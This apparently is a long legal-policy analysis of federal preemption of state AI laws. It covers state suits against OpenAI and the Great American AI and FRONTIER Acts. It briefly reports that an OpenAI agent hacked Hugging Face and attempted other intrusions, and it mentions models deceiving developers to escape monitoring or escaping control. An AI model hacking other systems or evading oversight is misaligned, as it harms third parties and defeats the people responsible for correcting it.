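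State attorneys general have resisted broad preemption from the start. In May 2025 a bipartisan group of 40 asked Congress to reject the moratorium. They have an institutional interest in the outcome, since they enforce all three frontier laws, but they do not oppose federal regulation as such. In September 2026, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to immediately create "a comprehensive regulatory framework for AI development," according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). That request is consistent with opposing preemption, because a federal floor would satisfy it and leave state laws in place.

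### Do airlines and electricity support going slowly?

Bullock uses history to argue for gradual preemption. He contends that Congress, courts and the states have always divided authority over important new technologies through years of back-and-forth, and that no one could have drawn the right boundary at the start.

Airlines are one of his main examples. The 1978 ban on state airline rules covered only rates, routes and services, and left in place state laws on lost luggage, airport zoning and airport security staff. By then governments had regulated aviation for decades and knew which rules they were displacing. A ban on all state laws "regulating airplanes" would have been unthinkable. The comparison is a good argument against the 2025 moratorium, which was about as broad.

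The aviation example works less well as an argument for waiting. Congress began licensing pilots and aircraft in 1926, when commercial aviation was still young. In 1958, after fatal collisions between military and civilian planes that followed separate flight rules, it created a new federal agency to replace state regulation of the airspace with "a uniform and exclusive system", a phrase Fu and Phillips-Robins quote. So on safety, the federal government acted early and eventually took over a whole field. This is consistent with Bullock's rule that policy should come before preemption, since Congress supplied federal rules each time, but it fits less well with his preference for narrow preemption.

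History also can't show that the gradual approach was the best one available. Bullock's examples show that Congress usually took this approach, but they don't prove his claim that it is "the only sensible approach that exists". Fu and Phillips-Robins, who read the history much as he does, caution that Congress did not always get it right.

The pace of change is a problem for both sides. Electricity took until about 1925 to reach half of American homes, so governments had decades to learn from it. AI has moved much faster, and Bullock favors short time limits because a boundary drawn today may soon be out of date. But slow trial and error is also less attractive when the errors could be catastrophic. A town could learn from a badly buried power line without intolerable harm, whereas the frontier laws address incidents that could kill more than 50 people.

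His electricity example also shows the danger of striking down state rules before federal ones exist. Cities regulated power companies first, and the states began to take over in 1907. Courts then struck down state rules on electricity sold across state lines, with the Supreme Court's main decision coming in 1927. Congress did not give a federal agency authority over those sales until 1935, so for eight years neither the states nor the federal government could control the price of wholesale power that crossed a state border. The Justice Department's task force could produce the same result for AI. If it persuaded the courts that state frontier laws burden interstate commerce too heavily, developers would be free of the duties in those laws until Congress imposed its own.

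## State consumer-protection enforcement against AI companies

Between June and November 2026, at least ten states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. Every state has a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and the suits relied mainly on those bans. Because the bans apply to every business, most proposals for federal preemption would leave them in place. But in September Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. If the judge agrees, Florida will have used a consumer-protection law to control how a company builds AI.

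### How a ban on deception applies to a chatbot

Florida's law prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in selling or offering almost any good or service. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) sets out the tests that courts apply. A company acts deceptively if it says, does or leaves out something likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to that consumer's detriment. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that its benefits do not outweigh.

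Neither test refers to any particular technology, so a judge can apply them to a chatbot as easily as to a used car. "No law has an AI exemption," the privacy group EPIC wrote in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

A company can stop a deception by correcting or dropping a false statement, but it can usually end an unfair practice only by changing the product. Unfairness claims are therefore more likely than deception claims to affect how a company designs its models.

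Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation. "Willful" includes cases where the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so the state does not have to prove intent. ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion. By comparison, the maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. A general consumer law may therefore expose a developer to larger penalties than a law written for frontier models.

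### From joint letters to lawsuits

State attorneys general started with joint letters. In 2025, 44 of them told the major AI companies to keep chatbots from having sexual conversations with children. Another letter that year asked the industry to address sycophantic and delusional answers that flatter users or encourage false beliefs. In 2026 a bipartisan group demanded that xAI stop its chatbot Grok from generating sexual images of real people without their consent. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes all three. The letters have no legal force, but they make it harder for a company to argue later that it could not have known of the problem.

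Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The complaint appears to be the first of its kind, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it gave false and dangerous answers, including advice on suicide and violence. The state also accuses the company of negligence and creating a public nuisance.

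The complaint cites a federal children's privacy law only to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair under Florida law, and it expressly disclaims any federal claim. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

On October 14, eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for an association of privacy professionals, says that Arizona's complaint is a good guide to the states' consumer-protection theories. Arizona alleges that OpenAI:

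- made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers and human oversight;
- hid design features, such as flattery and a human-like manner, that make users dependent on the chatbot;
- designed an addictive and dangerous product without adequate age checks or testing;
- offered unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice; and
- failed to secure its test environments and hid the hacking incidents that resulted.

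The states want civil penalties, deletion of data and court orders that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI has specific safeguards.

Oregon followed on November 17 with a $2.035 billion suit against OpenAI in Multnomah County Circuit Court. The state accuses the company of endangering children and misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety (Oregon Department of Justice, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*, 2026).

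OpenAI says that ChatGPT has protections for children and that it will keep improving them. In August, before the eight states sued, it released a version for teenagers with stronger limits on subjects such as suicide and sexual content. The states' allegations may therefore all concern an older product, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), though the states doubt that the new version is any safer. None of these suits appears to have reached trial, so the allegations remain untested in court.

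Republican attorneys general brought most of these cases, including seven of the eight filed in October, while their party's leaders in Washington were trying to stop states from regulating AI. This split makes Congress less likely to take away the states' general consumer-protection powers.

### Florida's request to control new models

In a motion dated September 28, Florida asks the judge for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. The injunction would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and from letting minors in Florida use ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). It would also bar the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and from collecting data on children under 13 without parental consent. Florida also objects to ChatGPT's use of first-person language and to features that prolong conversations.

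Most of the evidence for the request about new models concerns AI agents, which can carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In July, people discovered that an OpenAI agent had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Florida also cites an attack on RubyGems, a service that programmers use to share code, and attempted hacks of US government websites. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, argues that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

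These incidents are good evidence that OpenAI has had trouble controlling its agents, but they fit awkwardly into a consumer-protection case because the victims were other organizations, not Floridians who had trusted an advertisement. Florida connects them to consumer law by alleging that OpenAI falsely said it tested ChatGPT adequately.

If the judge accepts only that deception theory, OpenAI could comply by making more modest claims about its testing. But Florida also alleges it was unfair to offer a dangerous product without adequate testing. To rule on that claim, the judge would need to form a view of how much testing is adequate, which is one of the main questions a federal law on frontier models would settle.

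Florida's request resembles Illinois's requirement for independent audits, but it would apply to only one company, and no legislature has defined the safeguards. OpenAI builds its models in California and sells much the same ones everywhere, so an order from a court in Highlands County, Florida, could affect users across the country. The June complaint asked only for an end to unlawful practices "in the State of Florida", so OpenAI could argue that the later request is too broad. The judge does not appear to have ruled on the request yet.

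### Which remedies would change how a model is trained

OpenAI can change much of what ChatGPT does without retraining the underlying model. It can check users' ages, add warnings, give the model standing instructions before each conversation, or run separate software that blocks certain answers. Training, by contrast, changes the model's weights, which changes its behavior wherever people use it.

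| What the states want | What OpenAI could change in the product or its advertising | What it might have to change in training or testing |
|---|---|---|
| No false claims about safety | Correct or drop the claims | Nothing, unless it wants to keep making them |
| No use by minors in Florida | Check ages | Nothing |
| Parental consent for young children's data | Add consent screens | Exclude chats without consent from future training |
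| Deletion of data | Delete stored chats | Possibly retrain models that have learned from them |
| No human-like first-person language | Add standing instructions or filters | Fine-tune the model if those prove unreliable |
| No features that prolong use | Add break reminders and time limits | Fine-tune the model to flatter users less |
| No new models without independent safeguards | Nothing | Change how it develops models |

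Only the last of these demands is clearly about development. OpenAI could meet several others with changes that apply in one state. For example, it could require proof of age only in Florida, but it would be very unlikely to train a separate model for Floridians.

The wording of a court order could matter more than its subject. If a judge tells OpenAI to install a filter against advice on self-harm, the company knows what to build and doesn't have to change the model. If the judge orders that ChatGPT never encourage self-harm, OpenAI can choose its method, but it may have to retrain the model if filters keep failing. That could happen, since the watchdog group Common Sense Media said in October that some of the protections in OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers did not work as intended.

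Consumer-protection suits can also affect AI development even if no court orders a change. The National Law Review commentary on Florida's suit advised companies to keep thorough records of safety reviews and tests, because Florida alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal warnings. The commentary also warned that liability could extend to companies that fine-tune or deploy someone else's model. A developer that expects a jury to read its test results has a reason to test more carefully, or perhaps to keep fewer records.

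### When a court treats a chatbot as a product

Product-liability law lets people sue when a defective design injures them, as when a car's fuel tank explodes. An important early ruling on chatbots came in Megan Garcia's 2024 lawsuit against Character.AI, whose users talk to artificial characters. Garcia sued after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of the characters.

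In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal district court in Orlando, allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas or expression in its conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

The ruling is a limited precedent. It does not bind other courts, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. The alleged defects also included the lack of age checks, which the company could add without retraining a model. The ruling supports treating a chatbot's design as a possible product defect, but it does not establish that a company must train its models in a particular way.

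OpenAI has invoked the First Amendment in a suit by a woman whose husband died in a mass shooting at Florida State University. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and she told a federal court in October that free speech does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

The defense that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech could push plaintiffs toward claims about how OpenAI designed and tested the model. A claim that ChatGPT gave a bad answer could fail if judges accept that defense. Claims about false advertising, missing age checks or skipped safety tests are safer.

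The states had investigated Character.AI after Garcia's suit and found potential violations of consumer and privacy law. After the company later filed for bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general asked on October 14, 2026, for protections for users in any sale of the business. The company had voluntarily restricted some features for minors, so a buyer could lift the restrictions. A buyer might also get users' private conversations about their mental health and relationships. Product changes such as these restrictions are quicker to make than changes to a model, but they are also easier to reverse if no court has ordered them.

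### Who can investigate these companies

The states would need technical expertise to prove their claims about testing. There appears to be no public count of how many attorneys general employ people who can evaluate an AI model. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the states have so far drawn on a shared and limited body of evidence, including chat logs and whistleblower accounts. Florida's complaint also relies heavily on news articles, published studies and OpenAI's advertising.

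That evidence may be enough to show that ChatGPT did not behave as OpenAI promised. It is much less useful for judging whether the company tested a model properly. For that, the states need internal records, which they can demand during a lawsuit, and experts who can interpret them. Coordination lets small offices share the cost, but each of the eight states still has to prove its own case.

The FTC can bring similar cases under Section 5 of the FTC Act. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots as companions. In October 2026, on the day the eight states sued, it reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy.

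On the public record, the states were quicker to sue than the FTC. By the time the FTC sent its October demands, Florida had been in court for more than four months, and 15 states led by Iowa had been investigating the Hugging Face hack since August. The FTC's inquiries could eventually produce better evidence than the states have now, but they may not lead to a lawsuit.

### The objection to fifty enforcers

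AI companies say that different state rules would make it harder to offer one product nationwide. *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort* (Gorecki, Chun and Singer, 2025) reports that leading technology companies supported the 2025 moratorium partly for this reason. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025) criticizes the moratorium but accepts that preemption could spare startups and smaller companies high compliance costs. OpenAI made a related complaint about the lawsuits, telling the Associated Press that it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

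Separate lawsuits could produce conflicting duties even if every state wants to protect children. One court might order OpenAI to monitor teenagers' conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts, while another might limit the data it can collect from them. A company might comply with both orders by offering different products in the two states, but that would not work if the orders required it to train its model in different ways.

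The attorneys general reply that people are being harmed while Congress deliberates. Kris Kobach of Kansas said that members of Congress had submitted more than 150 bills on the subject, most of which had not had a committee vote (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). He called it "foolish" to wait. Brenna Bird of Iowa said that separate suits let each state use its own consumer law, and Mike Hilgers of Nebraska wanted a Nebraska jury to judge the harm to Nebraskans.

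These are good reasons to let states act, but they do not answer the objection about conflicting designs. Local juries make conflict more likely because each can judge the same model differently. The risk is still mostly theoretical, because the October suits make the same core allegation and no court appears to have ordered OpenAI to redesign anything. The 40 attorneys general who opposed the moratorium also told Congress that they would welcome a federal partnership, and recalled an earlier proposal for a framework that federal and state governments could both enforce. Such a framework would give companies a common standard, although state courts could still interpret it differently.

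A preemption law that spared "generally applicable" laws would probably leave most of these suits alone, but its limits would be uncertain. *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (Bullock, 2025) points out that experts agree on little beyond the idea that a generally applicable law does not single out AI. It is unclear how courts would treat a general law that burdens AI more than other technologies. Haykel thought the 2025 moratorium might have voided Texas's consumer privacy law, because that law lets people opt out of some automated profiling. Montana's suit relies partly on the state's own consumer privacy law, so it could face a similar challenge.

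Even a suit under a clearly general law can lead to an order that applies only to AI, like the one Florida wants. As with the Wall Street settlements, Congress would have to decide which suits and which remedies a savings clause protects.

States could avoid conflicting orders by negotiating together. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over children's use of Facebook and Instagram, and promised stronger safety measures. The terms bound only Meta, which quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. A joint settlement with OpenAI would give it one set of duties, but the attorneys general and OpenAI's lawyers would be writing national rules in private, as Spitzer and the banks did in 2003.

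## The Great American AI Act and the line between development and deployment

The state lawsuits against OpenAI rely mainly on laws that bind every business. The Great American AI Act would leave those laws in place but bar states from writing rules for how companies build AI models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026, with the support of two other Republicans and two other Democrats. It is the most direct attempt so far to put the split between development and deployment into federal law.

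Both sponsors compromised. Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, accepted new federal duties for large developers, and Trahan, who had favored strong oversight of AI, accepted a limit on the states. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that she decided to act because of Mythos. Anthropic had announced that model in April, and its hacking abilities were unprecedented.

### What Section 121 would bar

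Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) forbids states, cities and counties to pass, keep or enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The ban would last three years. Because it covers passing a law as well as enforcing one, a state might not be able to pass a law during the ban that would take effect after it ended.

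The draft defines a model as the set of numerical weights, calculated from data by machine learning, that turns inputs into predictions. The definition has no minimum size, so it covers both frontier models and a small model that a lender trains to predict which borrowers will default.

Development covers a developer's work on a model before deployment. Anyone who fine-tunes an existing model becomes the developer of the new version. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its own patient records would therefore be a developer, at least for that work.

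Section 121 defines "deploy" as making a model available for use, copying or combination with other software. The draft has a different definition for its federal duties, under which a company deploys a frontier model only when it gives access to a third party that is not helping to develop or assess it. Section 121 has neither limit, so on a literal reading a company would deploy a model as soon as its own engineers started using it, and states could then regulate that internal use. The sponsors probably did not intend this, since they expected to displace the state frontier laws that require reports on internal use, but lawyers on both sides could dispute which reading applies.

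The savings clause protects general laws, common-law remedies and state rules on deployment, as well as the enforcement powers the draft gives to state attorneys general.

The protection for general laws would probably cover Florida's case against OpenAI. Under the draft, a state legislature could not require developers to test new models, but a state judge applying a general law might be able to halt work on them. OpenAI's one good reply would be to cite the draft's finding that model development requires "uniform Federal oversight". A court could block Florida's claim as an obstacle to that policy, as in *Geier*, despite the savings clause.

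### What Washington would require in return

The federal duties closely follow the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and Bullock found that parts of them copy California's SB 53 almost word for word. Large frontier developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework. All frontier developers would have to publish a report with each new model and tell CAISI about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

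The Future of Privacy Forum identified several differences between the draft and the state laws. Under the draft, companies with revenue of $50 million or less would not count as frontier developers, however large their models. An incident could be reportable even if it harmed no one, but the draft leaves out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

The biggest addition is an audit of each large frontier developer every six months by an organization licensed by CAISI. Unlike Illinois's auditors, the federal ones would also judge whether the company's precautions were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. In securities terms, this is closer to merit review than to disclosure, except that the auditor could not block the model's release. Bullock points out that the draft is unclear about what happens when an auditor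 finds the precautions inadequate. A company that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have to act on the findings.

Bullock still considers the federal version a substantial improvement on the state laws, because the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for what companies publish. He says that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its precautions in cursory, general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. He also expects auditors under the Illinois law to compete for business by being lenient, since the companies they audit choose and pay them. Federal licensing could counter that leniency if CAISI did it well.

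State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident and audit reports, and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per day of violation. If the Justice Department sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan compares this arrangement to the Clean Air Act and the federal law on children's online privacy, which states also help enforce. States would lose the power to write rules for model development but could still sue if federal officials did not.

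The draft also preempts state law by making licensed auditors immune from state and federal lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had audited. The only exception would be for willful misconduct that led to death or serious injury, and victims could bring such claims only in federal court. They would also face limits on pleading and discovery much like those Congress imposed on shareholders in 1995. The clause that preserves common-law remedies would not help them, because it limits only Section 121.

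The ban on state laws and the main federal duties would both expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. The ban would start first, because the draft does not delay it but gives large developers up to a year to publish their first framework and hire their first auditor. For much of that year, California would be unable to enforce its framework requirement, and no federal requirement would have replaced it. The federal requirement might then last only two years.

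Trahan's office presents the expiry date as a way to force Congress to stay engaged. It does give both sides a reason to negotiate again, because companies would want to keep the ban and safety advocates the duties. If Congress deadlocked, both the ban and the duties would lapse.

### Which laws the sponsors expected to displace

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws and "preempt" California's AB 2013 and part of its SB 942. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the bill makes no such distinction. Section 121 would displace all five. But federal duties would replace most of what the frontier laws require, while nothing mandatory would replace the other two.

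SB 942 requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. The draft would instead have the Commerce Department's standards institute develop voluntary standards.

California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a summary of their training data. Trahan's office objects that the law applies to companies of every size, and says the draft would concentrate reporting on frontier developers and spare startups and open-source projects. But frontier developers would not have to cover training data in the report they publish with each new model, which has ten required subjects, such as intended uses and risk assessments. Disclosing training data would therefore become optional for the largest companies as well.

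These lists would not bind a judge. In *Lindeen*, two congressional committee reports did not persuade the D.C. Circuit to narrow the SEC's power, and a question-and-answer sheet from one sponsor's office would carry less weight. Readers of the draft already disagreed about which state laws it would override. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the draft would not override Illinois's frontier law, which is on Trahan's list.

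### Bullock and Chilson on what the ban would reach

According to Bullock, no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so no court has decided what it means. He places its scope between those of two phrases familiar to courts. "Relating to" is broader and covers any state law with a connection to the federal subject. "Expressly regulates", from the federal law on spam email, is narrower and covers only laws that name the subject. Bullock expects courts to look beyond a law's wording to what it does in practice.

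His main precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's slaughterhouse rules. California had forbidden slaughterhouses to butcher pigs that could not walk and had banned the sale of their meat. It argued that the ban regulated only sales, which happen after slaughter. The Court unanimously rejected this argument, holding that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". It reasoned that if the ban were allowed, a state could impose any slaughterhouse rule by banning the sale of meat produced in ways it disapproved of.

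A state could try the same thing with AI by banning the sale of any chatbot whose model had not gone through a particular kind of training. Few lawyers would expect courts to uphold that law. Bullock argues that even a law that never mentioned training would probably be struck down if companies could realistically obey it only by changing how they develop models.

The comparison with meat is imperfect because the meat statute did not expressly protect state laws on sales, whereas Section 121 protects state laws on the "distribution, offering, or use" of AI products. If courts applied *Harris* in full, that protection would do little for laws about how a model behaves. But if they read the protection literally, states could get around the ban by attaching any training rule to the sale of a product. A judge might compromise by striking down laws that dictate how to train a model but upholding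 laws that forbid a harmful result and let the company decide how to prevent it.

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, answered Bullock in *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*. The missing word is "model". Bullock repeatedly describes the draft as preempting laws on "AI development", but Section 121 covers only the development of AI models. A chatbot or a hiring tool is a system built around a model. Chilson argues that AI "developers" in state laws usually means the companies that build such systems, and that the draft treats most of that work as deployment.

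Bullock and Chilson disagree, for example, about Texas's AI law. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt the law's ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. Chilson replies that the ban concerns systems, and that the Texas law does not let the attorney general seek penalties over a system that nobody has deployed.

Chilson is right about the text, and his point means that many state laws are not at risk. He is less convincing when he describes model development as the work of a few companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars. That is true of the most advanced models, but the draft's definition also includes the lender's small model for predicting defaults and the hospital's fine-tuned model. Many companies that sell or use specialized AI tools would therefore qualify as model developers for part of what they do.

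### Three state laws under both readings

| Law | Main requirement | Bullock's view | Chilson's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013 | Developers publish a summary of their training data | Displaced | Parts probably displaced |
| Idaho's SB 1297 | Chatbot operators make disclosures, respond to suicidal users and protect minors | Uncertain | Survives |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Companies that build or use automated decision tools owe duties to the public | Almost certainly displaced | Mostly survives |

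The California law is the easiest to classify because it requires information about training. California could still argue that the law doesn't regulate development, since it only requires a document when a company releases a system and leaves the company free to train as it likes. A court would probably reject that argument. SB 53 also consists largely of duties to document and disclose, so if Section 121 didn't cover such duties, the ban would not apply to the laws the sponsors most wanted to replace.

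Idaho's law applies to an "operator", meaning anyone who offers a conversational AI service to the public. Bullock places it among the child-safety laws that companies might realistically be able to satisfy only by training or fine-tuning a model. Chilson answers that an operator can comply without changing the model, by using age settings, parental controls, output filters and a procedure for directing people in crisis to help. Many operators rent their model from another company and could not retrain it. The law also protects a model's developer from liability when another company runs the chatbot and breaks the rules.

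Chilson has the better argument about Idaho's law. A parental control is plainly separate from the model's weights, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concludes that laws on companion chatbots would be unaffected. Bullock's concern is stronger for a law that forbids a chatbot from ever encouraging self-harm, because a company whose filters kept failing could argue that the state was regulating development.

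Colorado's law is harder to place. It covers technology that processes personal data and produces results used to make or assist decisions about individuals. It puts duties on companies that build these tools or their components and on companies that use them.

Suppose three companies sell hiring software in Colorado. The first rents a general-purpose model and gives it written instructions for ranking applicants. The second fine-tunes an open model on past applications, and the third trains its own model from scratch. Colorado could enforce all the duties it imposes on the first company, which has not developed a model. The other two have developed models, so they could argue that Section 121 exempts them from any duty that concerns how they trained or tested those models. Applicants would face much the same risk of unfair treatment from all three companies.

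A company might even fine-tune a model slightly to make that argument. The restaurant chain that raised $5 million could similarly avoid state review by picking a different securities exemption. The employers who use the hiring software would have to obey Colorado's law in every case.

Bullock therefore goes too far in expecting the draft to displace the Colorado law, and Chilson is too confident that most of the law's developer duties would survive. A judge would probably strike down particular duties as they applied to particular companies, and the litigation could take years.

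### Whether safety can be left to deployment

Another objection is that the split would fail however courts read it, because the important safety work happens before a model is deployed. In *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, argues that companies that deploy someone else's model cannot correct a dangerous or biased one because they have no access to its weights or training data. The group adds that when a model causes harm, the developer's records are often the only evidence of what went wrong.

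Opponents of regulation said something similar about California's AB 1064, which was written to restrict the deployment and operation of chatbots that posed certain risks to children. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) recalls their claim that the bill would still force companies to "modify how their underlying models are trained and evaluated". A company could argue in court on the same grounds that a state's deployment law was really a development law. The letter also notes that leading AI companies, in their own safety frameworks, treat filters added after training as a thin last line of defense.

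Americans for Responsible Innovation overstates the point when it says only developers can make the changes that matter. Companies can add age checks and filters, as in OpenAI's case, and an employer can test a hiring tool on its own applicants and stop using it if the results are discriminatory. States could hold that employer liable, which would give it a reason to buy a better tool. People who sue under general civil rights laws can also demand a developer's records during discovery.

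These methods have limits. A small landlord has little influence over the company that trained its tenant-screening model, and discovery helps only after someone has been harmed and found a lawyer. The group is largely right about catastrophic risks. Before a model is deployed, a thief could steal its weights or it could escape its developer's control, and a state that regulated only deployment would have no rule to enforce.

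Because safety depends on training, the draft has a problem however courts read it. If courts judge a state law by its practical effect, states will have the least power over the harms that only better training can prevent. If courts judge it by its wording, states can keep demanding results that require retraining, and the strictest state could then set the terms for the whole country, which the sponsors wanted to avoid. Better definitions could reduce the number of disputed laws but would not remove this conflict.

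### Why the draft met so much opposition

House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft within hours. Co-chairs Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer wrote in the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". According to DLA Piper, the draft incorporated two of Lieu's bills and one of Foushee's. Lieu later said that it left too many issues uncovered, and he promised a Democratic framework by the end of the year, according to 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework anyone had published, so he responded to the commission by asking which bill did meet the moment.

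In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, the presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union answered "Hard no" and called the bill a giveaway to the AI industry. The draft would require employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, and would fund better data on how AI affects jobs. It would not restrict how employers use AI to hire, pay or dismiss people. It would leave general labor laws in place, so workers would mainly lose the chance of future state rules on how companies design the models used in those decisions.

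Child-safety groups feared losing the state chatbot laws, and two of them, Common Sense Media and ParentsTogether Action, were among the more than 130 groups that signed the Demand Progress letter. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter of the draft, said that it preserved "the ability of states and parents to protect children" (quoted in Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). She is probably right about laws like Idaho's. But the draft contained no child-safety rules to replace any state law that a court struck down, and Bullock thought it made no political sense to threaten laws with such strong public support.

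Demand Progress and its allies also argued that the ban could deter states from enforcing their AI laws even without a court ruling against those laws. A state attorney general with a small budget might not enforce an AI law at all if that meant years of litigation against some of the world's richest companies. This is one of the more serious objections because it holds even if Chilson's narrow reading is correct, as long as that reading remains unsettled. Attorneys general have been willing to sue OpenAI, but mainly under general laws that the draft clearly protects, and a state enforcing a new AI-specific law would be in a weaker position.

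More than 200 state legislators of both parties, from 42 states, signed another letter against preemption, described in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*. They wrote that the draft would override state laws on model development "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". That is wrong for frontier models, which would face substantial federal duties, but largely right for all other models, which the ban covers and the duties do not. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, argued in Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", which the draft does not do for most models.

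Republicans resisted for opposite reasons. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called federal preemption a "non-starter". Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies. Obernolte needed the requirements to win over Democrats and the preemption to win over industry, but each gave some Republicans a reason to vote no. Bullock observed that neither sponsor appeared to have party leaders' backing.

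Industry was friendlier. The trade group NetChoice supported the effort in general but worried that the audits and data-sharing rules could expose trade secrets. *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, a statement from the Center for Data Innovation (Maldonado, 2026), called the act one of the most serious federal attempts yet at a coherent framework.

Eight days after the draft's release, the Commerce Department used export controls to prohibit Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock and Chilson both saw such improvised federal action as a reason for Congress to legislate. Bullock suggested limiting the ban to state laws on catastrophic risk, where the draft included federal duties of the same kind. He predicted that most AI-safety groups, and probably many child-safety advocates,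 would then support the bill or stop opposing it.

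## The FRONTIER Act: matching what states lose to what Washington does

Seven weeks after publishing the Great American AI Act, Obernolte and Trahan replaced its ban on state laws about model development with a narrower one. Their new bill, H.R. 9925, would stop states from requiring AI developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits, or report safety incidents. It would create federal duties of the same three kinds. They introduced it on July 23, 2026, with two other Republicans and two other Democrats, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

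Bullock, who had urged Congress not to pass the earlier draft as written, called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in *What They're Saying*, a set of reactions collected by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. He thought it would be hard to pass, though. The new bill matches the authority states lose to what the federal government does much more closely than the draft did. Some gaps remain, a few of which depend on a single word.

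### Which companies would owe what

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set a company's duties by tier, based on how much computing it used to train its models, how much it earned and how much it spent on AI. The earnings and spending tests would cover the previous three years and include affiliated companies. A company in a higher tier would also have the duties of the lower tiers.

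| Tier | Test | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; register with the Commerce Department; report on risks from internal use |
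| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed assessor to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

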